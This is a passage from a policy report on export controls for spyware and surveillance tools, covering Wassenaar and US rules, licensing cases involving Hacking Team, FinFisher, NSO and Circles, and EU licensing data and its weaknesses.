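The 2019 meeting also added software that analyses communications for law enforcement. To need a licence, the software must search material that a telecoms company hands over, using personal details such as a name or phone number. It must also be able to map a person's relationships or track their movements. The entry excludes software for billing, mobile payments and managing network quality. It partly fills the gap that the 2013 internet surveillance entry left, because the software does not have to run on a national-scale network and can track movements instead of mapping relationships.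 Unlike 4.A.5, the entry specifies the user, covering only software designed or modified for law enforcement.

### The American rule of 2021

The United States adopted the intrusion software entries on 21 October 2021, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). The rule was due to take effect on 19 January 2022, but the bureau postponed it to 7 March, as Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) reports. The new date was more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision.

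The rule keeps the amended Wassenaar wording and adds a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. An exporter that meets its conditions can ship a controlled item without applying for a licence. Whether it can use ACE depends on the destination, the customer and the intended use:

- ACE is not available for the countries under the strictest American restrictions.
- It is generally not available for government customers in a wider group of countries that the United States lists because of national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes.
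- Private customers in some of those countries also fall outside it, with exceptions for banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies, and for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.
- An exporter cannot use it anywhere if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system or its data without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

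The last condition separates penetration-testing tools from spyware, which 4.A.5 treats alike, because a penetration tester has the client's authorisation, while police who secretly infect a suspect's phone do not have the suspect's. As worded, the condition rules out ACE for a spyware sale even to a friendly government, although the exporter can still apply for a licence. The older American controls on surreptitious listening devices also still apply and require a licence worldwide.

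The bureau expected the rule to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year. For the new intrusion software categories, it estimated that 1,010 shipments would qualify for the ACE exception and 50 would need an application. It had no shipment records for those categories and worked from broad figures on technology exports, so these estimates are rough. Even so, the burden appears far lighter than under the 2015 proposal, which had no comparable exception.

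ACE also covers the internet surveillance systems on the 2013 list. The bureau included them partly in response to comments on the earlier proposal, although these systems had drawn far fewer complaints than intrusion software.

### Technique, purpose or user

A definition based on technique lets the exporter and the licensing officer classify a product by examining it, without knowing who will buy it. This approach worked tolerably for internet surveillance systems because few products combine all the functions in that entry. It worked badly for intrusion software because attackers and defenders use the same techniques, and more precise technical language would probably not have solved the problem.

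A definition based on purpose would have handled the penetration-testing framework better. The 2017 exemptions and the consent condition in ACE both moved in this direction, and the EU went further in 2021 with a definition based on covert surveillance. But the authority usually has to learn the purpose from the seller or the buyer, and both may have reasons to misdescribe it. A spyware company can call its product a testing tool, and Anderson feared that makers of internet surveillance systems might similarly relabel theirs as marketing software.

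In 2016 testimony for the Carnegie Endowment, Maurer proposed sorting exports mainly by user. Sales to countries with systemic human rights violations would need approval, which the government would refuse by default if it had evidence of past abuse using such technology. For sales elsewhere, companies would only have to notify the government. The 2021 rule resembles this plan, but its country groups mostly reflect security and weapons concerns. Israel and Taiwan are in some of these groups, while a government that spies on its journalists but raises no such concerns may be in none.

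The record best supports using technique to decide which products come under review, and purpose and user to decide which sales need permission. The United States adopted roughly this combination. It is much less burdensome for researchers, but there is little evidence on whether it has stopped abusive sales. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, argues that assessing this would require systematic data on applications, approvals and refusals.

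The over-broad wording also harmed the people it was supposed to protect. Korzak finds that worries about cybersecurity overshadowed human rights concerns in the American debate for several years. The United States, home to most of the world's cybersecurity companies, had no specific control on intrusion software until 2022, although encryption rules already covered many of the products.

An AI provider that told its model to refuse all code for hooking or memory scanning would repeat the mistake in the 2013 definition, because people who write firewalls also need that code. The provider could ask about consent, which is also a criterion in ACE, but it cannot prosecute a customer who lies.

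## How licensing authorities judged the buyers, 2013 to 2021

From 1 January 2015, a European company needed a licence to sell a spyware system outside the EU. National authorities therefore had to decide which foreign police forces and intelligence agencies could buy one, and they refused a fair number of applications. The table totals the figures Bromley and Maletta collected for all listed surveillance tools in the years with data on both licences and refusals.

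| Year | Licences granted in the EU | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 139 | 17 |
| 2017 | 192 | 34 |
| 2019 | 44 | 81 |
| 2020 | 37 | 32 |
| 2021 | 115 | 35 |

Authorities seem to have been warier of spyware than of other tools. In 2017 they granted 16 licences for intrusion software systems and refused 13, whereas they granted 168 for phone interception equipment and refused 20. The comparison is rough because national reporting is patchy.

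The totals also don't show who the buyers were or how much each licence allowed. An individual licence covers a particular export, while a global licence lets a company sell to many countries without seeking approval each time. EU governments reported only seven licences for intrusion software systems in 2015, the same year Italy gave one spyware company permission to sell to 46 countries.

### Italy and Hacking Team

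Hacking Team sold police and intelligence agencies a program that gave them real-time access to a target's phone or computer. By 2014 there was plenty of public evidence about its customers. Human Rights Watch had documented the Ethiopian government using the program against journalists and opposition members abroad. Security researchers had found that the United Arab Emirates used it against the activist Ahmed Mansoor, who is now serving a 15-year prison sentence. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found signs of it in Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt.

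According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, the campaign group sent Citizen Lab's evidence to the Italian export authorities in March 2014 and asked them to impose a catch-all control on everything Hacking Team sold. The ministry in charge did so because of human rights concerns, and the company had to apply for permission for every export. Hacking Team then told its contacts in the government and the security agencies that the requirement could destroy it.

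In April 2015 the ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence instead. This loosened the controls on Italy's best-known spyware maker only three months after the EU had begun to control spyware exports. A company needs a licence to export a product on a control list, but the authority is free to grant a very permissive one. Hacking Team still had to report its export destinations, so the ministry could learn of a sale to Egypt without having decided whether to allow it.

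In the summer of 2015 someone broke into Hacking Team's systems and published its internal files, including details of all its customers. One customer was Egypt, where Privacy International traced the company's technology to the Technical Research Department, a secretive agency that buys surveillance equipment. Privacy International wrote to the ministry again, asking whether officials examined each of Hacking Team's exports, and got no answer. The licence stayed in force until spring 2016.

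A United Nations inquiry had more effect in Sudan than Italian licensing did. Investigators monitoring the arms embargo on Darfur asked Hacking Team about Citizen Lab's findings, and the company cancelled its Sudanese contract. Hacking Team told them it had no "current" business in the country, an answer that did not cover its earlier sales there.

Italy revoked the global licence at the end of March 2016, two years before it was due to expire. According to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked*, the official explanation was that the licence no longer served the public interest. The ministry gave more detail in a statement that appears in Motherboard's *Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware*. It knew that the company had exported to Malaysia, Egypt, Thailand, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Lebanon and Brazil in 2015, and it cited "changed political situations"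 in one of these countries, which it did not name.

Many observers assumed that the ministry meant Egypt, where the Italian graduate student Giulio Regeni had died under torture a few weeks earlier. Two years of published evidence about abusive customers had not changed the ministry's mind. If the observers were right, it changed its mind because of the death of an Italian citizen and the diplomatic quarrel that followed.

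After the revocation, Hacking Team could still sell within the EU without a licence and could apply for individual licences to sell elsewhere. Its chief executive, David Vincenzetti, reminded staff that they had already worked under the same restrictions from October 2014 to April 2015. Prosecutors in Milan reportedly began looking into the company's past exports, and its spokesman replied that all of them had complied with the law at the time. He may well be right about sales under the global licence, since the Italian government had authorised them in advance.

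### Germany and FinFisher

FinFisher, a group of companies based in Munich, made a similar program called FinSpy. The German government was much stricter than the Italian one. *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, 2023) states that Germany has not licensed any exports of surveillance software since 2015. Yet current versions of FinSpy kept appearing in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey.

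The Turkish copy of FinSpy appeared in the summer of 2017 on a website that imitated the opposition's campaign site. Visitors who downloaded what looked like an app for demonstrators installed the spyware on their phones. *Illegal Spyware Exports*, by the German civil liberties organisation GFF, explains that technical analysis dated this version to after the licence requirement began in 2015, so FinFisher could not have exported it before exports required a licence. GFF filed a criminal complaint in July 2019 together with ECCHR, Reporters Without Borders and the news site netzpolitik.org.

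WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023) quotes the Munich prosecutor's account. FinFisher could still sell within the EU, and a general EU licence covered a short list of friendly countries such as Japan and the United States. The new licensing requirement applied to all its other customers, which the prosecutor believes threatened the group's existence. The managers allegedly decided to serve these customers without a licence, nominally through a company in Bulgaria, while the business was still run from Munich.

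At the end of January 2015, four weeks after the requirement took effect, FinFisher allegedly arranged a €5.04 million contract to supply Turkey with monitoring software, hardware, training and support. The contract listed the Bulgarian company as the seller and a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara, which does not exist, as the recipient. The prosecutor alleges that the real customer was MIT, the Turkish intelligence service.

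The charges in the FinFisher case allege concealment. They do not support accounts that the company moved its work to countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Bulgaria belongs to both the EU and the arrangement, so an exporter there needed a licence too. German investigators had help from Cyprus and Malaysia, which are not members, according to Duane Morris' *Germany* (2023), a law firm's note on the case, but the prosecutor maintains that Munich controlled all the group's business throughout. A supplier could also actually move to a country with laxer rules, which Korzak regards as an easy way around Wassenaar controls.

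FinFisher denied breaking the law. *German Made State Malware Company FinFisher Raided* (Meister, 2020) quotes the chief executive's sworn declaration that FinFisher GmbH, one company in the group, had never sold or distributed the software in Turkey. That wording would be consistent with a sale through a different company. FinFisher also won an injunction against netzpolitik.org's early reporting because a Berlin court considered the accusations unprovable and the coverage one-sided. The complainants had a copy of the spyware from a Turkish website, which was good evidence that somebody had used FinSpy there but could not establish who had exported it.

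Investigators had search and seizure powers that the journalists lacked. In October 2020 they spent three days searching 15 offices and homes around Munich and a related company in Romania. The authorities later seized the group's accounts. According to ECCHR, FinFisher then had to stop trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022. On 3 May 2023 the prosecutor charged four former managing directors with intentionally violating the licensing requirements. Neither ECCHR nor GFF reports a trial or verdict since then, so the allegations remain unproven. Seizing the accounts did more to stop FinFisher than any licensing decision, but it came about seven years after the Turkish contract.

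### Israel and NSO Group

Israel applies the Wassenaar list without being a member, but Korzak notes that Israel's controls on intrusion software are less strict than the 2013 entries. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the spyware Pegasus, needs permission from an export control agency within the defence ministry both to market it abroad and to sell it. Buyers must promise to use Pegasus only to investigate terrorism and serious crime.

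A defence ministry that licenses a powerful intelligence tool has its own reasons to approve a sale. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexico and Panama moved towards Israel's positions in United Nations votes after they acquired Pegasus. The newspaper had earlier reported that NSO cancelled its Saudi contracts after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and that the Israeli government encouraged the company to resume work in Saudi Arabia. Israel also reportedly blocked a sale of Pegasus to Ukraine because it did not want to anger Russia. In these cases officials appear to have judged sales by their effect on Israel's foreign relations, which is a poor guide to how a buyer will treat its own journalists.

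In July 2021 a group of news organisations led by the French non-profit Forbidden Stories published the Pegasus Project. They had obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. NSO denied any connection with the list, and a number's presence on it does not prove that anyone attacked the phone. Amnesty International's laboratory provided stronger, forensic evidence when it examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus infections or attempted infections on 37.

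The project also implicated governments that no export authority would normally consider risky. Several EU member states had apparently used NSO's products, and a European Parliament inquiry later found that some EU governments had used spyware against their critics for "purely political purposes".

In November 2021, weeks after the United States put NSO on its Entity List, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries eligible to buy Israeli cyber tools from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico were among those removed. The ministry also rewrote the buyers' declaration to define terrorism and serious crime more narrowly. Under a looser definition, a government could call a dissident a terrorist and claim to have complied with the declaration.

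The shorter list was a real restriction, but it sorts buyers by country, so it offers no protection where a generally lawful state has one intelligence service that spies on the opposition.

### NSO's own checks on its customers

NSO had its own screening process in addition to the ministry's. In a transparency report published in June 2021, less than three weeks before the Pegasus Project, the company said it had 60 customers in 40 countries and had turned down more than $300 million of business after human rights reviews. It said it had also cut off five customers for misuse since 2016, losing more than $100 million in revenue.

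If these figures are accurate, the reviews were more than a formality. Outsiders had almost no means of checking them, however, because NSO did not name the customers it had accepted, refused or cut off. They could not even establish which governments had licensed its exports. NSO's then owner, the investment firm Novalpina Capital, claimed in 2019 that Bulgaria and Cyprus had granted the group licences, and Bromley and Maletta cite a report that both countries denied it. (Bulgaria did license exports by Circles, a company affiliated with NSO.)

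NSO also had limited knowledge of how its customers used Pegasus. The company maintained that it did not operate Pegasus for them and could not see whom they targeted. When it received a complaint, it could demand the customer's usage logs and suspend the service if the customer refused. An investigation therefore usually depended on someone outside the company first discovering the infection, which Pegasus is designed to prevent. Researchers could confirm particular attacks by examining victims' phones, but they could not determine how many attacks NSO's reviews had prevented.

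### The argument that police need these tools

Spyware companies tell critics that police and intelligence services have legitimate reasons to buy their products, and governments agree. According to Bromley and Maletta, governments have argued since the early 2000s that internet messaging services and end-to-end encryption make traditional interception through phone companies ineffective. Some governments have asked technology companies to build back doors into their products, but a back door can create a security flaw for every user, while spyware can be aimed at one suspect. Most states cannot develop spyware themselves and depend entirely on private suppliers.

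This is a good argument against banning the trade altogether. The German federal police and the Berlin police, for example, both bought FinFisher's software. But the argument does little to justify a particular sale. Egypt's police investigate murders and bombings, and they can use the same copy of a program on a murder suspect's phone and on a journalist's. Almost every agency that a licensing authority considers will have some legitimate work to do. It is harder to judge whether courts, prosecutors or anyone else in the buyer's country can stop the agency from going beyond that work.

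The alarm over licensing also suggests that both companies relied heavily on doubtful customers. Hacking Team told officials that having to apply for each export could destroy it, and the Munich prosecutor described the licence requirement as an existential threat to FinFisher. Delay and paperwork might explain some of this alarm, but a company whose revenue came mainly from the EU and its close allies would have had much less to fear.

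### Four causes of failure

A sale to an abusive agency can get past a licensing system in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The authority does not know the real user | The invented customs office in the FinFisher charges | Confirm that the buyer exists and find out who controls the seller |
| The authority knows about the user and allows the sale | Hacking Team's exports to Egypt | A duty to refuse, and publication of decisions |
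| An approved user misuses the tool | Pegasus on journalists' phones | Usage records, and power to suspend the service |
| The tool passes to someone else | Gamma's claim that a copy may have been stolen | Technical locks, and checks after delivery |

A licensing procedure is better designed to prevent ignorance of the user than any other failure, because the exporter has to name the buyer. In the FinFisher case, however, the German authorities received no application for the Turkish contract. Without one, they could have discovered the false buyer only by investigating the company, which they began to do after private organisations brought them evidence.

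Better information would have made little difference in Italy. When the ministry granted the global licence, it already had Citizen Lab's findings and had acted on them once. Israel renewed its support for sales to Saudi Arabia after the Khashoggi murder had become notorious. In the best-documented cases of this period, officials had enough evidence to refuse but had commercial or diplomatic reasons not to refuse.

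Misuse by an approved user is harder to prevent at the licensing stage, because vetting can establish who the customer is but can't predict whom it will target two years later. An agency may buy spyware to pursue drug cartels, use it for that purpose, and then start spying on reporters after an election or a scandal. An AI provider takes the same risk when it lets a vetted police force use its models for work they would otherwise refuse.

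When a supplier says its product was diverted, it is difficult to tell whether that is true or an excuse. When researchers found FinFisher's software on the computers of Bahraini activists in 2012, Gamma, the British-German group to which FinFisher then belonged, denied selling it to Bahrain and suggested that somebody might have stolen a demonstration copy. Files leaked from the company two years later indicated that Bahrain had been a customer. Diversion does occur in the arms trade, and software is easier to copy than a weapon. But spyware needs continual updates and technical support, so a supplier should normally be able to tell who is running it.

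### Switzerland's duty to refuse

A Swiss ordinance of May 2015 addresses the problem of officials who know the risk of a sale and approve it anyway. It requires them to refuse a licence for internet or mobile surveillance equipment if there is reason to believe the final recipient will use it for repression.

The EU's common rules on arms require governments to refuse an export where there is a "clear risk" of internal repression. For surveillance tools on the dual-use list, governments only had to "take into account" those rules, and the recast regulation of 2021 did not substantially change that wording. Human Rights Watch argues that a duty to consider a country's human rights record is not enough to prevent exports to places where abuse is likely. The Wassenaar Arrangement's guidance is weaker still, since it recommends that states consider human rights when they export conventional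 weapons but makes no equivalent recommendation for dual-use items.

If the law only requires an official to consider human rights, he can write that he has considered Egypt's record, decide that trade or cooperation against terrorism matters more, and still comply. Under the Swiss wording, he would have to find no reason to expect repression, which would have been hard to maintain about Egypt in 2015. The ordinance could therefore have affected Hacking Team's exports. It would not have stopped an exporter that hid the buyer and never applied for a licence.

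A duty to refuse also depends on someone being able to check how officials apply it, since they can always decide that the evidence is too weak to require a refusal. Most states publish too little data for anyone to check. Bromley and Maletta identify Britain and Switzerland as the two main exceptions. Both publish data detailed enough to identify licences for surveillance tools, but only Switzerland also publishes its refusals.

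## The European Union's catch-all rule and its results, 2021 to 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) replaced the 2009 rules on dual-use exports and took effect on 9 September 2021. It kept the Wassenaar-based control list and added a catch-all control, Article 5, for surveillance products not on the list. It required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to publish yearly figures on applications and decisions. Markéta Gregorová, who led the European Parliament's work on the regulation, predicted that the new controls would keep powerful European surveillance technology away from dictators.

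### What the rule covers

Article 5 applies only to cyber-surveillance items. The regulation defines these as dual-use products that are "specially designed" for watching people covertly through the data in computer or telecoms systems. The product may monitor that data, extract it, collect it or analyse it. It has to do only one of these four things, whereas a system had to meet six conditions at once to fall under the 2013 Wassenaar entry on internet surveillance.

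The words "specially designed" still exclude many products. Under the Council of the European Union's 2024 guidelines, a product meets the definition only if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it can have other uses. Software that a network operator uses to monitor its customers' traffic therefore falls outside the definition, even though a government could spy with it. A general-purpose AI model would presumably fall outside for the same reason.

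In an October 2024 SIPRI analysis, Bromley and Maletta name some unlisted products that the rule might cover. One is a service that tricks mobile operators' servers into revealing a phone's location. Others are data retention systems and some of the scanners that organisations use to find weak points in their own networks but that attackers can use too. The rule might even cover components, such as internet traffic inspection equipment that a customer later builds into a surveillance system.

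The buyer's intended use must also involve internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Repression includes torture, disappearances and arbitrary detention. A violation can be serious without being widespread if its effect on the people concerned is severe enough.

### Three ways to trigger a licence requirement

| Who acts | What they know or suspect | What happens |
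|---|---|---|
| The licensing authority | The buyer intends, or may intend, a prohibited use | The authority informs the exporter, which then needs a licence |
| The exporter | It is aware that the buyer intends a prohibited use | It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| The exporter, in states with a stricter national rule | It has grounds for suspecting that the buyer intends, or may intend, a prohibited use | It needs a licence |

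The authority can act when misuse is only possible, but in most member states the exporter has to act only if it knows that misuse is intended. Suppose a company wants to sell unlisted phone-location software to a foreign interior ministry, and its sales staff have read that the ministry's police used a rival product to track protest organisers. In Italy, which has the stricter rule, the company would probably need a licence because it has grounds for suspicion. In Germany or France, it could argue that it does not know what the ministry intends and so has nothing to report.

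A May 2026 notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists only nine member states that have adopted the stricter rule in full: Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Belgium has adopted it in part, and the other 17, including Germany, France, Greece and Spain, have not adopted it. Six of the 17 (Austria, Czechia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg) do apply a suspicion test to unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons programmes or break arms embargoes. These governments evidently consider the test workable, but they have not extended it to surveillance technology.

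### What an exporter knows and what it must find out

A rule that depends on what an exporter knows gives companies a reason not to ask questions. The guidelines define awareness as "positive knowledge of the intended misuse", so a theoretical risk is not enough. But to discourage deliberate ignorance, they also require exporters to take steps to learn enough about a sale to assess its risks. Germany's export authority warns, in a leaflet quoted by Human Rights Watch, that "passivity does not protect" and that deliberately looking away may count as awareness.

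The guidelines list warning signs that exporters should look for. Some concern the product:

- The seller markets it for covert surveillance.
- Someone has misused a similar product for repression or serious abuses.
- Someone has used it unlawfully to spy on a member state or an EU citizen.
- The sale includes items that could help to set up or customise a system with a known record of misuse.
- The product, or a similar one, is on an EU list of unlisted items that now need a licence.

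The others concern the buyer:

- It has an obvious relationship with a foreign government that has a record of repression or serious abuses.
- It belongs to armed forces or another group that took part in a conflict involving such abuses.
- It has previously exported surveillance tools to countries where their use led to repression.

These are sensible questions, and Hacking Team's sales to Egypt would have raised several of them. But they concern a buyer's record and do little to establish its identity, so they would not have exposed, for example, the non-existent customs office in the FinFisher charges. An AI model might detect a sign of the first kind in a customer's request, such as an instruction to hide an app from the phone's owner, but it rarely has any information about the buyer's record.

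The EU list mentioned among the product signs is also hard to get onto. The Commission can publish an entry only after all 27 member states have notified it that the same kind of transaction should need a licence. A single government can therefore keep a product off the list to protect a local exporter.

Human Rights Watch objects that the guidelines encourage exporters to look for warning signs but don't require it, and that reporting a risk is against the exporter's interest. The guidelines do describe screening as a requirement, but their detailed steps are only recommendations. Following those steps could lose a company a sale if it discovered a risk. A company that skipped them would face a penalty only if an authority later showed that it had known about the intended misuse or had deliberately avoided finding out.

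### Little sign of use

In October 2024, SIPRI described use of the catch-all as "limited to date" and suggested that exporters did not understand how to apply it. That is plausible, since the guidelines appeared more than three years after the regulation took effect. Businesses commenting on a draft in 2023 had asked for concrete examples and case studies, but the final version contained no case studies.

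Later figures suggest that the rule still produces few licence applications. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024:

- 233 were for telecommunications interception systems.
- 46 were for communication monitoring software.
- 18 were for intrusion software.

These three categories are all on the control list. That leaves 23 applications for everything else, including internet surveillance systems, code-breaking tools and any unlisted products. If the Commission counted each application once, the catch-all led to at most 23 applications that year, and possibly none. The figure does not include sales that companies dropped because of the rule, or notifications after which the authority required no licence.

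Mulassano points out in *Dual-use goods* that there were no applications for forensic tools, although EU companies make them. Sweden's export authority gave a partial explanation when Human Rights Watch asked about MSAB, a Swedish company whose products bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents. The authority replied that such devices may fall under an exception, because the guidelines exclude tools not specially designed for covert surveillance.

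A protester whose phone the police have confiscated knows that they have it. In that sense the search isn't covert, even if the police go on to read years of private messages. Trade data that Human Rights Watch consulted show that MSAB exported extraction products to India every year from 2023, but these exports do not appear in the EU's surveillance figures. The group has no evidence that the Indian authorities misused the products.

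### Why the refusal rate says little

Member states issued 330 licences for cyber-surveillance items in 2023 and refused 20. In 2024 they issued 293 and refused 13. Refusals made up 5.7 per cent of decisions in 2023 and 4.2 per cent in 2024. Refusal rates were much higher in earlier years, at 65 per cent in 2019, 46 per cent in 2020 and 23 per cent in 2021, according to figures that Bromley and Maletta collected.

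The figures don't show whether governments became more lenient just as the new regulation took effect. The refusal rate may have fallen because exporters learned which customers authorities will reject and stopped applying to sell to them, which would be a sign of success. Concealed sales don't affect the rate. If the German charges are accurate, FinFisher's contract with Turkey produced neither a licence nor a refusal.

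The counts are also unreliable. Only 14 member states supplied data on surveillance exports in each of 2022 and 2023. Sweden confirmed that it had refused exports in both years, yet it reported zero applications for 2023 and withheld the number for 2022. The EU total may therefore include Sweden's refusals but not the applications that led to them.

Most importantly, the rate does not show who received the other 96 per cent. A single sale to an agency that tortures dissidents could do great damage, while 293 sales to well-supervised police forces would be harmless. An AI provider that publishes the percentage of surveillance requests its model refuses would have the same problem, because that percentage depends heavily on what people ask.

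An outsider judging the licensing system would need to know at least which product went to which country, and preferably to which agency. Article 26 of the regulation seems to require much of this. It calls for an annual public report on the number of applications by item, the member state concerned, the destinations and the decisions.

In January 2024 the Commission issued guidelines under which member states report items and destinations in separate tables. Decisions appear only as EU-wide totals. A reader can learn that companies applied to export interception systems and that some company applied to export something to Rwanda, but not whether the Rwanda application was for an interception system or whether it was approved.

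The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these products that fuller data could identify them and breach commercial confidentiality. In its guidelines, the Commission adds that the data could undermine restrictive licensing decisions, presumably by showing competitors where a refused company had hoped to sell. Human Rights Watch replies that the regulation requires statistics, not company names, and that national authorities should already have removed anything confidential before sending their data to the Commission.

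The Commission is probably right that in a country with one or two manufacturers, the product and destination can identify the seller. But legislators presumably knew the industry was small when they asked for this information. Switzerland and Britain already publish more detailed data.

### What 27 information requests produced

Human Rights Watch tried to fill in the missing connections by asking the licensing authorities of all 27 member states, between November 2024 and February 2026, for the data they had sent to the Commission. Seven states supplied documents: Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden. Eight authorities, two of them in Belgian regions, replied that they had reported no surveillance exports. The other 12 requests failed. Among them, France did not answer, and Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, all among the largest exporters, refused.

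Some of the refusals are hard to defend. The Netherlands withheld data even though a version of it was already on a ministry's website. The Dutch and Slovenian authorities asked the Commission how to respond, then sent Human Rights Watch refusals that copied the Commission's suggested wording almost exactly. Several states cited trade secrets or national security, but the documents other states released contain only totals and two-letter country codes, with no company names or technical details.

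In two cases the totals were enough to match a product to a country. Bulgaria supplied data on licences granted rather than on applications, and the data show that in 2022 it approved exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan. Researchers had already documented the Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists and civil society groups.

In 2023, Poland received export applications only for interception systems and refused none. Rwanda was among the destinations, so Human Rights Watch could infer that Poland had licensed these systems for export there. Rwandan authorities have reportedly used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017.

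The Polish ministry responded that several agencies had examined the risk of human rights violations and that "no such risk was identified". This is a remarkable finding given the Rwandan government's record. The ministry might have had good reasons to trust the agency that was buying, but neither the data nor the reply identifies it. The study shows that an authority can consider human rights, as the regulation requires, and still approve a sale that looks dangerous from outside. It does not show that anyone used the Polish equipment against a journalist.

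Both cases involve products on the control list, so neither government needed the catch-all to stop them.

### The Bulgarian licences for Circles

The May report could not establish which company had sold equipment to Azerbaijan. Human Rights Watch suspected Circles, NSO Group's Bulgarian affiliate, but had no proof. On 18 June 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) published an account of Bulgarian licensing records from 2018 to 2023 that name Circles as the exporter. The organization checked the documents' metadata and found that their export codes matched those the Bulgarian ministry had already released.

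The licences cover customers in 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates, and describe four products. Landmark locates phones through the mobile network, and VOLE intercepts calls remotely. Saphire sends a mobile operator a command to assign a phone a new internet address, most likely so that someone can intercept the phone's traffic. Pixcell imitates a phone tower.

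The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression* gives details of individual licences:

- Azerbaijan's Foreign Intelligence Service was the customer for a phone-tracking system under a licence valid until December 2023.
- Serbia's interior ministry was the customer for a portable phone-surveillance device priced at $18,254, a few months before the country's December 2023 elections.
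- The UAE's Signals Intelligence Agency was the customer for a $10,000 VOLE system in 2018, through a local intermediary.

The Next Web describes these as purchases, but Human Rights Watch stresses that a licence permits an export and does not prove that it took place. Some of the licences predate the 2021 regulation, so those are not evidence of how the new rules work. The licences for Azerbaijan and Serbia are better evidence because Bulgaria issued them after the regulation took effect.

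In these cases the authority knew the product and the customer. Bulgaria is one of the nine states that apply the stricter suspicion rule to unlisted items. Under that rule officials review more sales, but it doesn't stop the sales they approve.

Bulgaria's foreign ministry told Politico that, according to Circles' documents, the technology was for fighting crime and terrorism and for search and rescue. The ministry said it assesses "all relevant circumstances". The economy minister had written to Human Rights Watch in April that Bulgaria does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments. The ministry's answer relies on the seller's claims about its customers, and neither statement explains why officials believed those claims about Azerbaijan's foreign intelligence service.

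The Commission answered that member states "are solely responsible for licensing decisions". That is legally accurate, but it means no EU body can overturn a bad national decision, even though all 27 states share the same rules.

Greece had made a similar decision about spyware. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that the Greek government had confirmed licensing the Intellexa consortium to sell its Predator spyware to Madagascar. The control list already covered such systems, so Greek officials had the power to refuse. The United States later sanctioned Intellexa. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted its founder, Tal Dilian, who also co-founded Circles, but the case concerned surveillance of people in Greece rather than exports. He has indicated that he is appealing.

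### The case for licensing

Bromley and Maletta take a more favourable view of export controls than these cases suggest, arguing that controls and sanctions have "yielded significant results". To license exports, governments had to agree on which tools are most dangerous and describe them technically. Licensing lets them refuse sales or attach conditions, and lets prosecutors charge companies that export without permission. It also creates records of who sells what to whom.

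Human Rights Watch could trace the Circles approvals only because Bulgarian law required the company to apply for licences and officials kept the paperwork. Without licensing, the sales might have remained as little known as the Amesys contract with Libya was until 2011. The German case against FinFisher's managers also depends on the licence requirement.

But records can restrain officials only if someone outside the government sees them in time. Human Rights Watch obtained the Circles documents at least two years after the last licence in them, long after any equipment would have arrived. The two assessments are compatible, and Bromley was one of the expert reviewers of the May report. Licensing has given European governments the power to stop abusive sales and a record of their decisions, but there is only weak evidence that they use that power consistently.

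### The evaluation

The regulation requires the European Commission to evaluate how the rules have worked. The Commission announced the start of this evaluation on 25 June 2026 in *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). A consultation for specialists ran until 11 September and a public one until 15 October. The Next Web reported that the Commission should present a proposal by early 2027.

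Human Rights Watch wants compulsory due diligence with published findings, and authorities to withhold licences when they find warning signs. It also wants the exporter, end user, destination, value and outcome of every application made public, with reasons for each decision. SIPRI's more modest proposals include case studies for exporters and new guidance on judging a buyer's record with surveillance tools, because the EU's existing guidance on human rights risks deals with arms.

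The Commission also said that changes may be needed to address new security threats while reducing the burden on business, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, reports that the evaluation will examine whether the rules have made European exporters more competitive. A revision could therefore loosen some controls.

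The Commission could improve reporting without new legislation. Article 26 already asks for information on items, destinations and decisions, and the 2024 guidelines that separate them are not legally binding. If new guidelines combined them in one table, outsiders could ask Poland about a sale to Rwanda within a year or two, without filing 27 information requests or relying on a leak.

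## Blacklists, sanctions, lawsuits and voluntary codes, 2019 to 2026

A government can license only the exports that its own law covers. Israel decided whether NSO Group could sell Pegasus to Saudi Arabia, and the United States had no say. From 2019, American officials relied more on measures that name a company or person instead of describing a product.

A rule that names a company, such as NSO Group, doesn't have to define how spyware differs from a penetration-testing tool, the problem that held up the intrusion software controls for eight years. A government can also act on what a company has already done, without waiting for it to apply for a licence. But a company can change its name, owners or country, whereas spyware keeps its technical features when its owner changes.

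### What each measure cuts off

| Measure | What it cuts off | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | American goods, software and technology, unless the Commerce Department grants a licence | Foreign suppliers, sales to customers, American investment |
| Treasury asset freeze | Property in the United States and nearly all dealings with Americans, including banks | Business with foreigners who are willing to take the risk |
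| Visa ban | A person's travel to the United States | The person's business |
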